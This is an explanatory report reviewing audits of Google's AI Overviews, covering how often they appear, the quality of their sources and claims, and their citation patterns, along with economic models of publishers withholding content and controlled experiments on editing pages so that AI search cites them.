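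Xu and colleagues used a program to collect Google's trending searches every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. The program entered all 55,393 queries into a browser with no history, expanded any AI overview, and saved the links on the page. It then opened the cited pages, except those on social media.

Other researchers buy their data from SerpApi, a service that runs Google searches automatically. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared SerpApi's results for 100 queries with those from a browser signed in to one account. The two sets of sources were about as similar as those from two SerpApi runs of the same queries, so automated collection seems to be a fair substitute for real browsing, at least for that account.

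### Trending searches in spring 2026

Google showed an overview for 7,583 of the trending queries, or 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for everything else. Questions starting with "how" triggered an overview 84.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those starting with "who". The overall rate was low partly because fewer than 8% of the queries were questions, and about half were about sport.

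Rates also varied by topic, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. The rate was 7.5% for politics but 26.6% for health, so Google doesn't treat all sensitive topics alike.

The overviews contained 61,212 citations, about eight each. The researchers counted display advertising on 50.6% of the cited pages, but the true share is higher because they treated every social media page as having none. Google's search advertisements appeared on only 2.2% of results pages with an overview, but few companies advertise on searches for match results.

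### How often overviews appear

Estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview range from 13.7% to 67%. The highest figure in the table below comes from Aral, Li and Zuo's *The Rise of AI Search* (2026). They ran the same 11,372 queries in 2024 and 2025, so changes in what people search for can't explain the increase between those years. The Similarweb and Semrush figures come from Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

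| Source | Queries | Date | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues, US results | Fixed set, two-thirds of them questions | October to November 2024 | 42% |
| Pew Research Center | Searches by a panel of Americans | March 2025 | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues, US results | The same fixed set | August to September 2025 | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 typical user queries | December 2025 | 51.5% |
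| Agarwal and Sen | Searches by experiment participants | January to February 2026 | about 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | March to April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Similarweb | All queries | July 2026 | about 43% |
| Semrush | All queries | July 2026 | about 48% |

The choice of queries explains much of the range. If two-thirds of the trending queries had been questions, as in the set used by Aral and colleagues, overviews would have appeared on about 46% of them instead of 13.7%. Google also seems to show overviews less often for new topics. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 8.1% of trending queries. The rate was 4.8% for topics that had started trending within the previous five days and 12.7% for older ones.

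The most useful figures for a publisher estimating its losses come from searches that people actually made. Overviews appeared in 18% of those searches in March 2025 and about 42% in early 2026. Similarweb's estimates are similar, at about 15% in mid-2025 and 43% a year later. The 67% figure is better evidence of growth than of how often an ordinary user sees an overview.

Shops are probably more exposed to AI Overviews than they were at the start of 2026. In the browser experiment, only 6% of transactional searches triggered an overview, but Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* reports that coverage of the commercial keywords it tracks, such as those about reviews, prices and comparisons, rose from 46% to 88%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds* that coverage of review keywords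 alone rose from 30% to 89% in 12 months.

People who search for product comparisons are often still deciding what to buy. Grossman and colleagues found AI overviews on 88.2% of these searches but only 17.4% of plain product searches. A search for "best lawnmower for a small garden" is therefore much more likely to produce an overview than a search for a particular mower.

AI Overviews may also have become more common on searches for brand names. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that for most of September, overviews appeared on about 27% of the branded keywords the company tracks. The share jumped to 90.5% on 27 September and was still above 80% in early October. People who search for a brand often want its website, so these overviews may prevent fewer clicks than those on informational searches.

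Google can also change its treatment of a whole topic without announcing it. Aral and colleagues found overviews on 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Only half of those 2025 answers showed any references, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. They link the change to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025. But they collected data only in late 2024 and from late August 2025, so they can't tell when or why Google made the change.

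### Whether overviews cite better sources

Aral and colleagues found that overviews cite less credible sites than ordinary results do, while Xu and colleagues found the opposite. Aral's team used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, and compared the share of sites rated highly credible. Xu's team used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public, on which Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, and sites linked from the first page of results averaged 0.611.

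The disagreement probably has more to do with what Xu and colleagues compared the overviews with than with the choice of ratings, since overviews still scored higher when they tried Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. They counted every link on the results page, about 32 on average, and half of those links led to social media, video sites or forums, compared with only 14.2% of the overviews' citations.

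The overviews' advantage disappears when the comparison covers only the links nearest the top:

| Links compared | Average score, results page | Average score, overview |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

Searchers click the top results most, so overviews probably cite sites about as credible as the ones people would otherwise have visited, or very slightly less credible. Grossman and colleagues found a similarly small difference for queries about American politicians. Among rated sites, 11.4% of those cited in overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% of those in ordinary results.

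These ratings are of little use for judging small sites, because most have none. Aral and colleagues could rate only about a fifth of the domains they found. A small gardening site with excellent advice would probably be missing from both comparisons. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so a botanist's careful Facebook post gets the same score as a hoax on Facebook.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

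Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the text of the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages contradicted each other on 1.4%. Two people checked 100 of the model's classifications and agreed with 98.

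The true rate is probably lower than 11.0%. The model couldn't read the cited social media posts and videos, which may have supported some of the claims. If they supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed before the program opened them, so a correct temperature could look like an error. But the model missed about 17% of the facts when it split up the overviews, and nobody checked those.

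Unsupported claims were concentrated in a minority of overviews. About 42% had none, while in 2.7% more than half the claims were unsupported. Citing credible sites made little difference to how well an overview matched its sources.

A claim can match its source and still be false, as with the advice to eat rocks. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and the overview named Paul. It cited several pages, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported the claim.

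*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. When an AI Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases.

Chatbots have also credited the wrong sources, which matters to publishers. Aral and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers at Columbia University asked ChatGPT's search feature to identify the sources of quotations. It gave confident wrong answers in 146 of 200 attempts. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since, so the current error rate could be very different.

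### Reddit, Wikipedia, YouTube and news

In the overviews Xu and colleagues collected, the five most cited sites received 20.0% of all citations: YouTube (5.5%), Wikipedia (4.4%), Facebook (3.7%), Instagram (3.7%) and USA Today (2.8%). The top 100 sites received 57.1%, and the rest went to 7,366 others. Links on the results page were more concentrated, with 47.0% going to the top five sites.

Concentration also depends on the queries. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which covers models from several companies, the 200 most cited domains received only 32.6% of citations. Queries about the same few sports events probably lead to the same few sites, which would make the citations in the trending sample look more concentrated.

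Comparisons between services are more reliable when the queries are identical. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent 11,000 questions to Google and to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with web search turned on:

| Share of citations or links | OpenAI model with search | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
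| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

*News Source Citing Patterns* also found that OpenAI's models cited more news than other companies' models. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), news made up 31% of ChatGPT's citations and 16% of Perplexity's. ChatGPT's share there is more than four times the share for OpenAI's model in the table, probably because the prompts were different.

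Reddit's share varies even more. It received 0.9% of citations in the overviews collected by Xu and colleagues but 13% of Gemini's in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). It was the most cited site on both Google's AI search and xAI's chatbot Grok in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). People often use Reddit for advice on products and experiences, but those searching for trending sports topics seldom need such advice. Gemini's citations also depend on publishers' decisions, since many large news sites block the crawler that would let it use their pages.

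Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI overviews cited two of Google's own sites, YouTube and google.com, more often than ordinary results linked to them. Most other large sites appeared less often in the overviews than in ordinary results.

The number of citations per answer differs widely between audits. ChatGPT averaged 14.7 sources in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) and 2.0 in *What Drives AI Citations?*. Perplexity cited sources in every answer in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* but in only about 4% of answers in *What Drives AI Citations?*. A gap that large probably means the researchers tested different versions or settings.

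Audits also tend to overstate how often chatbots cite sources in everyday use. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that ChatGPT cited at least one page in 69% of answers, whereas Similarweb found citations for only 6.8% of Americans' ChatGPT prompts. Researchers usually ask questions that call for a web search, while ordinary users also ask for help with emails and homework.

A citation doesn't show how much of an answer came from the cited page. Huang and colleagues compared the wording of answers with that of the cited pages and found that Wikipedia contributed more than its share, while social media and forums contributed less.

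### Overlap with rankings and repeated queries

A high ranking on Google helps a site get cited but doesn't guarantee it. In the data from Xu and colleagues, 48.0% of the domains cited in an overview were among the first ten links on the results page, and 70.2% were among all of the page's roughly 32 links.

The overlap is smaller for individual pages than for whole sites. Grossman and colleagues found that 18% of the pages in either the overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. Each list had about nine pages, so they shared roughly three. Overviews and Gemini shared only about two, although Google makes both. Hordiienko (2025), in *Year in Search*, reports that about 95% of overview sources did not appear in the top 20 results. That figure is hard to reconcile with the academic audits, and Hordiienko works for Serpstat, which sells search marketing tools.

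Citations also change when someone repeats a query. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time, from the same place and on the same type of device. Their similarity scores imply that about 80% of the pages cited in an overview also appeared in the other run, compared with 88% for ordinary results and 63% for Gemini. About 70% of an overview's sources stayed the same between a phone and a computer.

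Trivial changes in wording had a large effect on which sources the overviews cited. The researchers changed "what is" to "what's", shortened a name or added a question mark. The similarity of overview sources, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top sources, fell from 0.69 for identical queries to 0.49 for reworded ones. For ordinary results, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

The owner of the gardening site therefore can't learn much by asking Google about dandelions once. The site could be missing from one AI overview and appear in the next, so the owner needs to repeat the query, vary the wording and record how often the site appears. A company that claims its edits got a site cited should also have to show repeated searches from before and after the edits.

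### What this means for small sites

Audits have produced conflicting results on whether overviews help or hurt small sites. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary results did, and less visited sites less often. Grossman and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction, with the top 1,000 sites supplying 36.5% of overview sources and 37.8% of ordinary results.

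The difference was much larger for the first source listed, which came from one of the top 1,000 sites in 40.0% of overviews, compared with 52.7% of ordinary results pages. The teams used different popularity rankings and different queries, either of which could explain their disagreement.

The sites that gain from AI overviews aren't necessarily small. Grossman and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary search, overviews were least favorable to sites ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in the world, which already have many visitors. Overviews also cited a larger number of distinct sites from outside the top 100,000 than ordinary results did. A specialist gardening site could benefit, especially if it ranks poorly on Google but has a page that answers a narrow question well.

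Most small sites that overviews cite are cited rarely. In the 40 days that Xu and colleagues studied, 56.2% of the sites cited in overviews appeared exactly once. The results pages linked to 15,383 different sites, about twice as many as the overviews cited. Overview citations are spread more evenly across sites than results-page links, but there are far fewer of them.

### Citations and clicks

Audits count citations, but a site can gain many citations without gaining many visitors. In the browser experiment, users clicked citations about three times per 100 overviews. If each overview has about eight citations, a site would get an average of one click for every 270 or so citations. Prominent links presumably do better. In December 2025, overviews showed three sources automatically, and users had to click a button or icon to see the rest.

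An audit weights rare and popular queries equally unless the researchers adjust for search volume. A site cited for ten questions that hardly anyone asks can look more successful than a site cited for one common question.

Southern (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, that Google's tool for site owners had begun to show clicks and click-through rates from both features. The gardening site can use these figures to see whether its citations bring visitors, but not how many people would have come without the overview. Google also plans to add each site's share of AI impressions, which could spare owners from running small audits of their own.

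## Economic models of being cited or withholding content

A publisher usually gains little by being the only one to withhold its text from AI Overviews, because Google can write much the same answer from other sites. If every publisher with a suitable page did the same, there would be no overview and they would all get more visits. Economists and computer scientists have also modelled a slower problem, in which fewer visits lead to less new content and eventually to worse answers.

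### What a site gains and loses

In their randomised experiment, Agarwal and Sen counted 38 organic clicks per 100 searches with an AI overview, and 61 when they hid the overview. About three of the 38 were on citations. A cited site gets a share of those three clicks, and perhaps some recognition from people who notice its name. It also loses a share of the 23 clicks that the overview removes.

The site loses those visits because the overview exists, whether or not it uses the site's text. If the site withholds a page, it is certain to lose the citation clicks, and it regains other visits only if the overview disappears or becomes less useful. Neither is likely if the gardening site has one of 50 good pages on dandelions, but if it has the only good page on a rare weed, withholding that page may be enough to remove the overview.

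Citations are a poor substitute for visits, even when they make a publisher's name familiar, because a citation that nobody clicks doesn't help the publisher win subscribers or learn what its readers want. Visits help with both, as Agarwal and Sen point out in an article for ProMarket.

### Which content is easy to replace

AI summaries most easily replace definitions, simple facts and short instructions, because a summary can contain everything the reader came for. Personal accounts lose more when summarized, and Zhang and colleagues use this to explain the growth in Reddit comments.

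Tools and communities offer more than text. A planting calendar can adjust to local frost dates, which a paragraph can't do, although a chatbot that runs calculations might. People who post in a gardening forum often want a reply from another gardener.

Original reporting is hard to produce but often easy to summarise. Somebody has to discover that a council secretly plans to sell a park before an AI system can report it, but the news then fits in one sentence. *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) describes a newspaper that spends years exposing an official's wrongdoing and keeps its report out of overviews. Its rivals write up the story and the overview cites them, so the newspaper loses the credit as well as the visits.

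David Buttle, a consultant who used to work for the Financial Times, told the Reuters Institute that publishers should offer more analysis, opinion, and recognisable faces and voices. Doing so may protect a newspaper's income, but it doesn't pay for investigations.

Referral data don't fully match this ranking. Shi and colleagues found that reference and technical sites received a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while ad-funded sites received a smaller share. But ChatGPT sends so few visits that a reference site can receive a large share of them and still lose readers overall.

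### A game with two publishers

Suppose two gardening sites are the only possible sources for an answer and normally split the clicks equally. Each gets 19 clicks per 100 searches with an overview and 30.5 without one. If only one site withholds its content, the overview still appears. Assume the site that withholds then gets 16 clicks and the other gets 22.

| | Site B stays in | Site B withholds |
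|---|---|---|
| Site A stays in | 19 each | A gets 22, B gets 16 |
| Site A withholds | A gets 16, B gets 22 | 30.5 each |

Each site does better by matching the other's choice. If B stays in, A gets 19 by staying in and 16 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 30.5 by withholding and 22 by staying in. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both sites stay in and one where both withhold. Economists call these Nash equilibria, because neither site can gain by changing only its own choice.

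Both sites prefer the outcome in which both withhold, so their problem is coordination. Neither needs to be very sure that the other will withhold. If A withholds, it loses three clicks if B stays in and gains 8.5 if B also withholds, so A can expect to gain clicks by withholding if it thinks there is more than a 26% chance that B will do the same (3 / 11.5).

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a site that stays in alone gets more than 30.5 clicks. If it gets 33 and the site that withholds gets five, each site does better by staying in, whatever the other does. Both then end up with 19 clicks, although each would get 30.5 if both withheld. A promise to withhold would no longer be enough, because each site would gain by breaking it.

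Citation clicks alone are too few to create that dilemma. If the site that stays in took only its rival's half of the three citation clicks, the split would be 20.5 to 17.5. It would need over 80% of the 38 clicks to get more than 30.5. That could happen if Google ranked sites lower for withholding. Agarwal and Sen say it is unclear whether appearing in overviews will affect ordinary rankings in the long run.

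Cohen and Davies call opting out "an act of commercial self-sabotage", based partly on Seer Interactive's comparison of cited and uncited brands. Because that comparison is flawed, the cost of withholding alone is probably much smaller than they suggest.

Payment can create the dilemma more easily. Suppose an AI company pays each site that stays in a fee worth nine clicks. A site that stays in alone now gets the equivalent of 31 clicks, more than the 30.5 it gets when both withhold, so each site has a reason to stop withholding. Both then stay in and get 28, which is more than the 19 they would get without the fee but less than if both had withheld.

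The company could even pay only site A. A would then stay in whatever B did, and B would stay in without payment, because 19 is still more than 16. Madhav Chinnappa, who worked at Google for over a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Such a deal could weaken the other publishers' bargaining position, just as paying only A weakens B's in the game.

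### Why more publishers make withholding harder

With many interchangeable sites, the AI overview may survive if just one of them keeps its content available. Suppose the gains and losses stay in the same proportion as in the two-site game, and each site decides independently. Withholding is then worthwhile only if there is at least about a 26% chance that all the other sites withhold too. With ten sites, each of the other nine must be at least 86% likely to withhold. With 100 sites, each of the others must be almost 99% likely to withhold.

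Small payments can also lead creators, one after another, to stop withholding their content from AI. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform, such as a video site, whose creators choose how good to make their content and whether to share it with the platform's AI. The platform gives a fixed fraction of its AI revenue to those who share. If nobody is sharing yet, a creator gains by sharing when that fraction is larger than the creator's proportion of all the content, weighted by quality.

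For example, suppose the platform pays out 8%. A creator with 5% of the content shares at once, but one with 8.3% doesn't. The first creator's content then improves the AI, which takes attention from everyone else. Withholding now protects less of the second creator's audience, so the payment needed to persuade that creator falls to 7.9% (8.3 / 105, if the AI uses shared content at full value). The second creator then shares too, which lowers the payment needed to persuade the next one. A creator with 40% of the content would still refuse, because sharing would strengthen the AI as a competitor for that creator's large audience.

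Coordination among publishers is more plausible when their content has few substitutes. That makes it less plausible for advice on removing dandelions, which thousands of sites around the world can provide, than for Danish local news, which few outsiders could replace. A Danish collective negotiates for almost the entire national news industry, and the Reuters Institute reports that no Danish news organisation has made its own deal with OpenAI. The collective hasn't secured one either.

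### A chatbot that weakens a forum

The two-publisher game takes the supply of content as given. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) studies competition over time between a chatbot and a question-and-answer forum such as Stack Overflow. The title refers to a result in traffic theory that adding a road can make everyone's journey longer.

In each round, people choose between the chatbot and the forum, mostly favouring whichever was more useful in the previous round. The chatbot becomes less useful the longer it goes without retraining, and the forum becomes less useful as people leave, because fewer remain to answer questions. The AI company earns money from users and pays for each training run, so it times its training to maximise profit.

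In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot is worth 3 to each user just after training, and its value halves every round. The forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and nothing if nobody does. If the company trains only once and everyone starts with the chatbot, the model's formulas give these results:

| Round | Share using the chatbot | Value of the chatbot | Value of the forum | Average value to users |
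|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Without the chatbot, everyone would get a payoff of 1 in every round. By round 7, users have received less in total than they would have from the forum alone, despite their early gains. No single person can fix this by returning to the forum, because it is useful only if many others return too.

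In this example, a profit-seeking company would train in seven of the 20 rounds rather than only once, and users would be better off than with the forum alone. The paper's main theorem is that under other conditions, even the most profitable training schedule leaves users worse off than with the forum alone. The company can train rarely and still keep its users because the forum has declined.

The model fits AI search only loosely, because a service that fetches current pages for each question doesn't go out of date between training rounds in the same way. In the model, the chatbot's value also depends only on when it last trained, as if good new material were always available, however few people still use the forum. The model therefore leaves out the damage to AI's own sources, although it does account for people losing an alternative to AI.

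### When the best publishers leave first

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) includes that second loss. In its model, publishers vary in quality, and a search engine keeps some fraction of each page's value instead of returning it as visits. Publishers can stay open to the engine's crawler, or block it and rely on income from subscriptions, licences and direct readers. Blocking has a fixed cost, while that income rises with quality.

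Suppose the best publisher would earn 100 from search if the engine returned all the value, and 60 from the alternatives, minus a fixed cost of 10. A weaker publisher has 40% of the best publisher's quality.

| Value the engine keeps | Best publisher, open | Best publisher, blocking | Weaker publisher, open | Weaker publisher, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 50 | 24 | 14 |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 16 | 14 |

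When the engine keeps 40%, both publishers stay open. When it keeps 60%, the better publisher leaves, but the weaker one stays because the fixed cost would use up too much of its alternative income. This lowers the average quality of the pages still available to the engine.

The publishers that stay also earn less and produce less. The model assumes they switch to content that goes out of date faster, such as live data, because the engine can replace lasting explanations more easily. If new content arrives faster than old content loses its value, the stock of content settles at a lower level. Beyond a threshold, the stock shrinks towards zero. Peyronnet proves that this threshold exists under the model's assumptions, but real websites could be close to it or far away.

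An engine that optimises only today's answers has no reason to limit what it takes from publishers until it reaches the threshold at which the best ones start to leave, and it may go past that threshold. An engine that maximises its long-run average return stays below it. Competition weakens this restraint, because each engine bears the full cost of sending more visits to publishers but shares the resulting content with its rivals. As the number of engines grows, the amount they take rises towards the threshold, provided that each further increase does at least as much damage as the last.

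This complicates competition policy. Google dominates search, so it would get most of the benefit from keeping publishers in business. If chatbots take much of Google's market, each company will have less reason to protect the sources they all use.

### When AI also makes content cheaper

*Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) models how AI both reduces publishers' visits and helps them write pages. In the model, people publish only if they expect enough visits to cover a fixed cost. The supply of content stays the same if AI reduces visits and that cost by the same percentage. If AI reduces visits by 20% and the cost by 10%, supply falls by about 11%. With the same loss of visits and a 40% lower cost, supply rises by a third.

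The randomised experiment found a 15% loss of clicks across all searches. By this rule, supply would stay the same if production costs also fell by 15%. Many sites could plausibly save that much on routine articles. But AI reduces costs most for pages that a summary can also replace, and much less for original work such as growing plants for a trial or persuading a witness to talk.

In Krasowski's model, lower costs bring in weaker publishers. A weak AI system reduces the quality of what people read, while a sufficiently good one raises it by combining many sources. The improvement depends on the assumption that every extra page makes the AI's answer better, however poor the page. But one bad source can do harm, as the AI overview that recommended eating rocks shows, so the optimistic case requires AI that is good at ignoring such pages.

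### How the feedback would work

AI answers that replace visits to a site could reduce its income and lead it to publish less, leaving later answers with fewer or older pages to draw on. Publishers may cut back even before their income falls if they expect an expensive investigation to bring few readers. Cohen and Davies argue that this particularly threatens work that costs a lot but has wide public benefits.

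Lost clicks may also make it harder to find good pages. Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, models visits as a source of both income and information about quality. When people visit fewer sites, ordinary search has less evidence about which are good. Its results get worse, which pushes more people towards AI answers. In the model, information that is costly to produce can stop being replenished even if every answer is accurate and users behave rationally.

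Stack Overflow's decline after ChatGPT's release gives the early steps some support. It is much less clear that AI answers have become worse as a result. Improvements in the models could hide a decline in their sources for years, especially on subjects where old pages remain correct. The damage would probably appear first in answers about new products, local events and recent software, which older pages don't cover.

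### What could prevent it

Payment could replace the lost income if the price is high enough. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when creators have strong rights over training data, a dominant AI company can offer too little to support the best work. In the paper's model, the most original creators are underpaid the most because the company prefers representative material. A collective that negotiates for everyone and pays each creator according to their contribution solves this, but only if it can observe those contributions accurately. To pay for pages used in grounding, it would have to know how much each page added to millions of answers.

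Some people will publish without being paid. Wikipedia editors don't earn money from page views, hobbyists enjoy writing about their gardens, and shops publish guides to help sell lawnmowers. Even a modest amount of such content changes Peyronnet's most extreme result, in which the stock of useful content disappears. If unpaid writers add five units a year and 10% of the stock goes out of date annually, the stock settles at 50 units even with no paid work. But volunteers may write less if they lose readers, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn, and they are unlikely to replace a newspaper's court reporter.

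AI companies have their own reasons to keep their sources producing content. In *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a model of competing creators on real click data. In the model, overviews reduced the search engine's long-term profit because creators put in less effort and users eventually left. Well-designed citations or payments could raise that profit in a range of realistic scenarios.

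An AI company could also decline to answer some questions. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025) models this as sending people to a forum, where their discussions produce new material for later training. In the model, this can raise both the company's long-term revenue and users' welfare. The paper acknowledges that competition could undo these gains, because a person who gets no answer from one chatbot may ask another.

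## Controlled tests of editing pages to be cited

Generative engine optimisation means editing pages so that AI search cites them more often or more prominently. Experiments show that some edits get a page more space in an answer when the page is already in the model's input. It is much less clear that edits help a page get found, and hardly anyone has measured whether they bring visits.

### The experiment behind the 40% figure

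In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the term and tested nine kinds of edit. They collected 10,000 queries, about 80% informational, from sources that included real Bing and Google searches, Oxford essay questions and debate topics, and kept 1,000 for the final test. For each of these, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a language model edit one of the five pages, chosen at random, and generated the answer again.

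Visibility here is a page's share of the answer, with more weight on text near the top. The five pages' shares add up to 100%, so an unedited page gets about a fifth.

| Edit | Average visibility | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | up 41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | up 31% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7% | up 28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | up 27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | up 18% |
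| Simplify the language | 22.0% | up 14% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | up 10% |
| Use unusual words | 20.5% | up 6% |
| Add keywords from the query | 17.7% | down 8% |

The widely repeated claim of gains "up to 40%" comes from the second row. In absolute terms, quotations added 7.9 percentage points.

### Working out a visibility score

The score credits each source with the words in the sentences that cite it, and counts later sentences for less:

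Visibility = sum of (words in each sentence citing the source × e^(−p/n)) / total words in the answer

Here p is the sentence's position, n is the number of sentences, and e is about 2.718. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets credit for half its words. The researchers then scale the scores so they add up to 100%.

Suppose an answer about dandelions has three sentences. The first has 12 words and cites site A. The second has 24 words and cites site B. The third has 24 words and cites B and C. With positions counted from one, the sentences' weights are 0.72, 0.51 and 0.37.

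| Source | Share of words | Weighted words | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 × 0.72 = 8.6 | 29% |
| B | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 × 0.51 + 12 × 0.37 = 16.7 | 56% |
| C | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 × 0.37 = 4.4 | 15% |

A and C supply the same number of words, but A has nearly twice the visibility because its sentence comes first.

Now suppose C adds a quotation, and the model cites C alone in the third sentence. C's visibility doubles to 30%, while B's falls to 41%. C had a link in that sentence both before and after the edit, so a reader might notice no difference. A large gain in visibility can mean very little to a publisher.

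### What the 2023 result leaves open

The experiment used only pages that were already among the five the model read, so the results can't show whether an edit would help a page become one of them. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated part of the test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, where quotations raised visibility by about 21%. But that test had only 200 examples, and the researchers uploaded the pages as files, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies.

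Publishers might also be unable to copy some of the edits honestly. A gardening site that has no real figures on dandelions, for example, can't add any without making them up. In one published example, the language model added a claim of "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots to an article about work. Martinez notes that the experiment didn't strongly check whether added statistics and references were true.

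The experiment also did not count clicks. If clicks rise in proportion to visibility, a 41% gain would bring a site about one extra visit for every 650 AI Overviews that cite it, based on the earlier estimate of roughly one click per 270 citations.

### The same edits on newer models

The gains are much smaller on newer models. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, repeated the test with two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3, using the same kind of queries and nearly the same formula. The changes in visibility are relative to an unedited page:

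| Edit | GPT-3.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | up 41% | up 10% | up 12% |
| Add statistics | up 31% | up 15% | up 11% |
| Add technical terms | up 18% | up 7% | down 3% |
| Add keywords | down 8% | up 2% | up 7% |
| Make the page more concise | not tested | up 17% | up 4% |

Making the text more concise was the best single edit on gpt-oss-120b but one of the weaker ones on Llama. An edit that works on one service may not work on another, or on the same service after its model changes.

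*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure, how early the answer cited a page, and found even less encouraging results. It tested about 1,900 queries in six subjects, including retail, video games and news. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject produced a statistically significant improvement, and all three involved recommending products rather than answering questions. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of the edits helped significantly. Adding statistics, one of the best edits in 2023, moved pages down about half a place in answers to ordinary web questions.

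Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures, because an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. They also argue that the position-adjusted scores from 2023 support their finding, but this is doubtful. In that experiment, quotations raised a page's share of words by 43% before adjusting for position and 41% after, so the extra words can't have come mostly at the end of the answer. The newer models and different queries probably explain some of the disagreement too.

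The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more than the edits. For retail queries, the best edit moved a product up by an average of 0.36 places, while putting its page first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77. Vishwakarma and colleagues, whose experiment Martinez summarises, varied 18 factors across 252,000 trials and six models. Relevance to the query and position in the input had the most influence on which source the model cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, but formatting alone had little effect.

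### Automatic rewriting

Newer systems learn which changes work instead of applying one edit to every page. AutoGEO, from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), learns rules about what an AI search engine favors and rewrites pages to follow them. Sourirajan and colleagues' system reads all five competing pages, then chooses a combination from 15 possible edits.

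On gpt-oss-120b, AutoGEO raised visibility by 36% and the newer system by 63%. On Llama, the gains were 18% and 46%. These are much larger than the gains from any single edit, but the systems also had more freedom to change the page. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method allowed to rewrite a whole page has an advantage over one that can only add a short passage, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

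The rewriting also made pages less faithful to their original content. A language model rated answers for faithfulness to the source, and the average fell from 8.3 without rewriting to 4.9 with the new system. Adding quotations alone reduced it to 5.1. Sourirajan and colleagues had told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or numbers. They argue that a low rating could reflect accurate additions as well as invented facts. That is fair, but it also means they can't show that the additions were accurate. A publisher using such a system would need someone to check every page, and would lose much of the saving from automation.

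### When every site edits its pages

These visibility scores always add up to 100%, so if every site edits its pages, the average gain must be zero. When Aggarwal and colleagues edited all five pages at once to add references to sources, the page that ranked fifth on Google gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They suggest that this could help small publishers compete with larger ones, but a page that ranks fifth already outranks thousands of others and isn't necessarily from a small site.

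Puerto and colleagues found the same loss of advantage when they increased the share of sites that used an edit. Early users gained the most, and the gain approached zero as the remaining sites adopted the edit.

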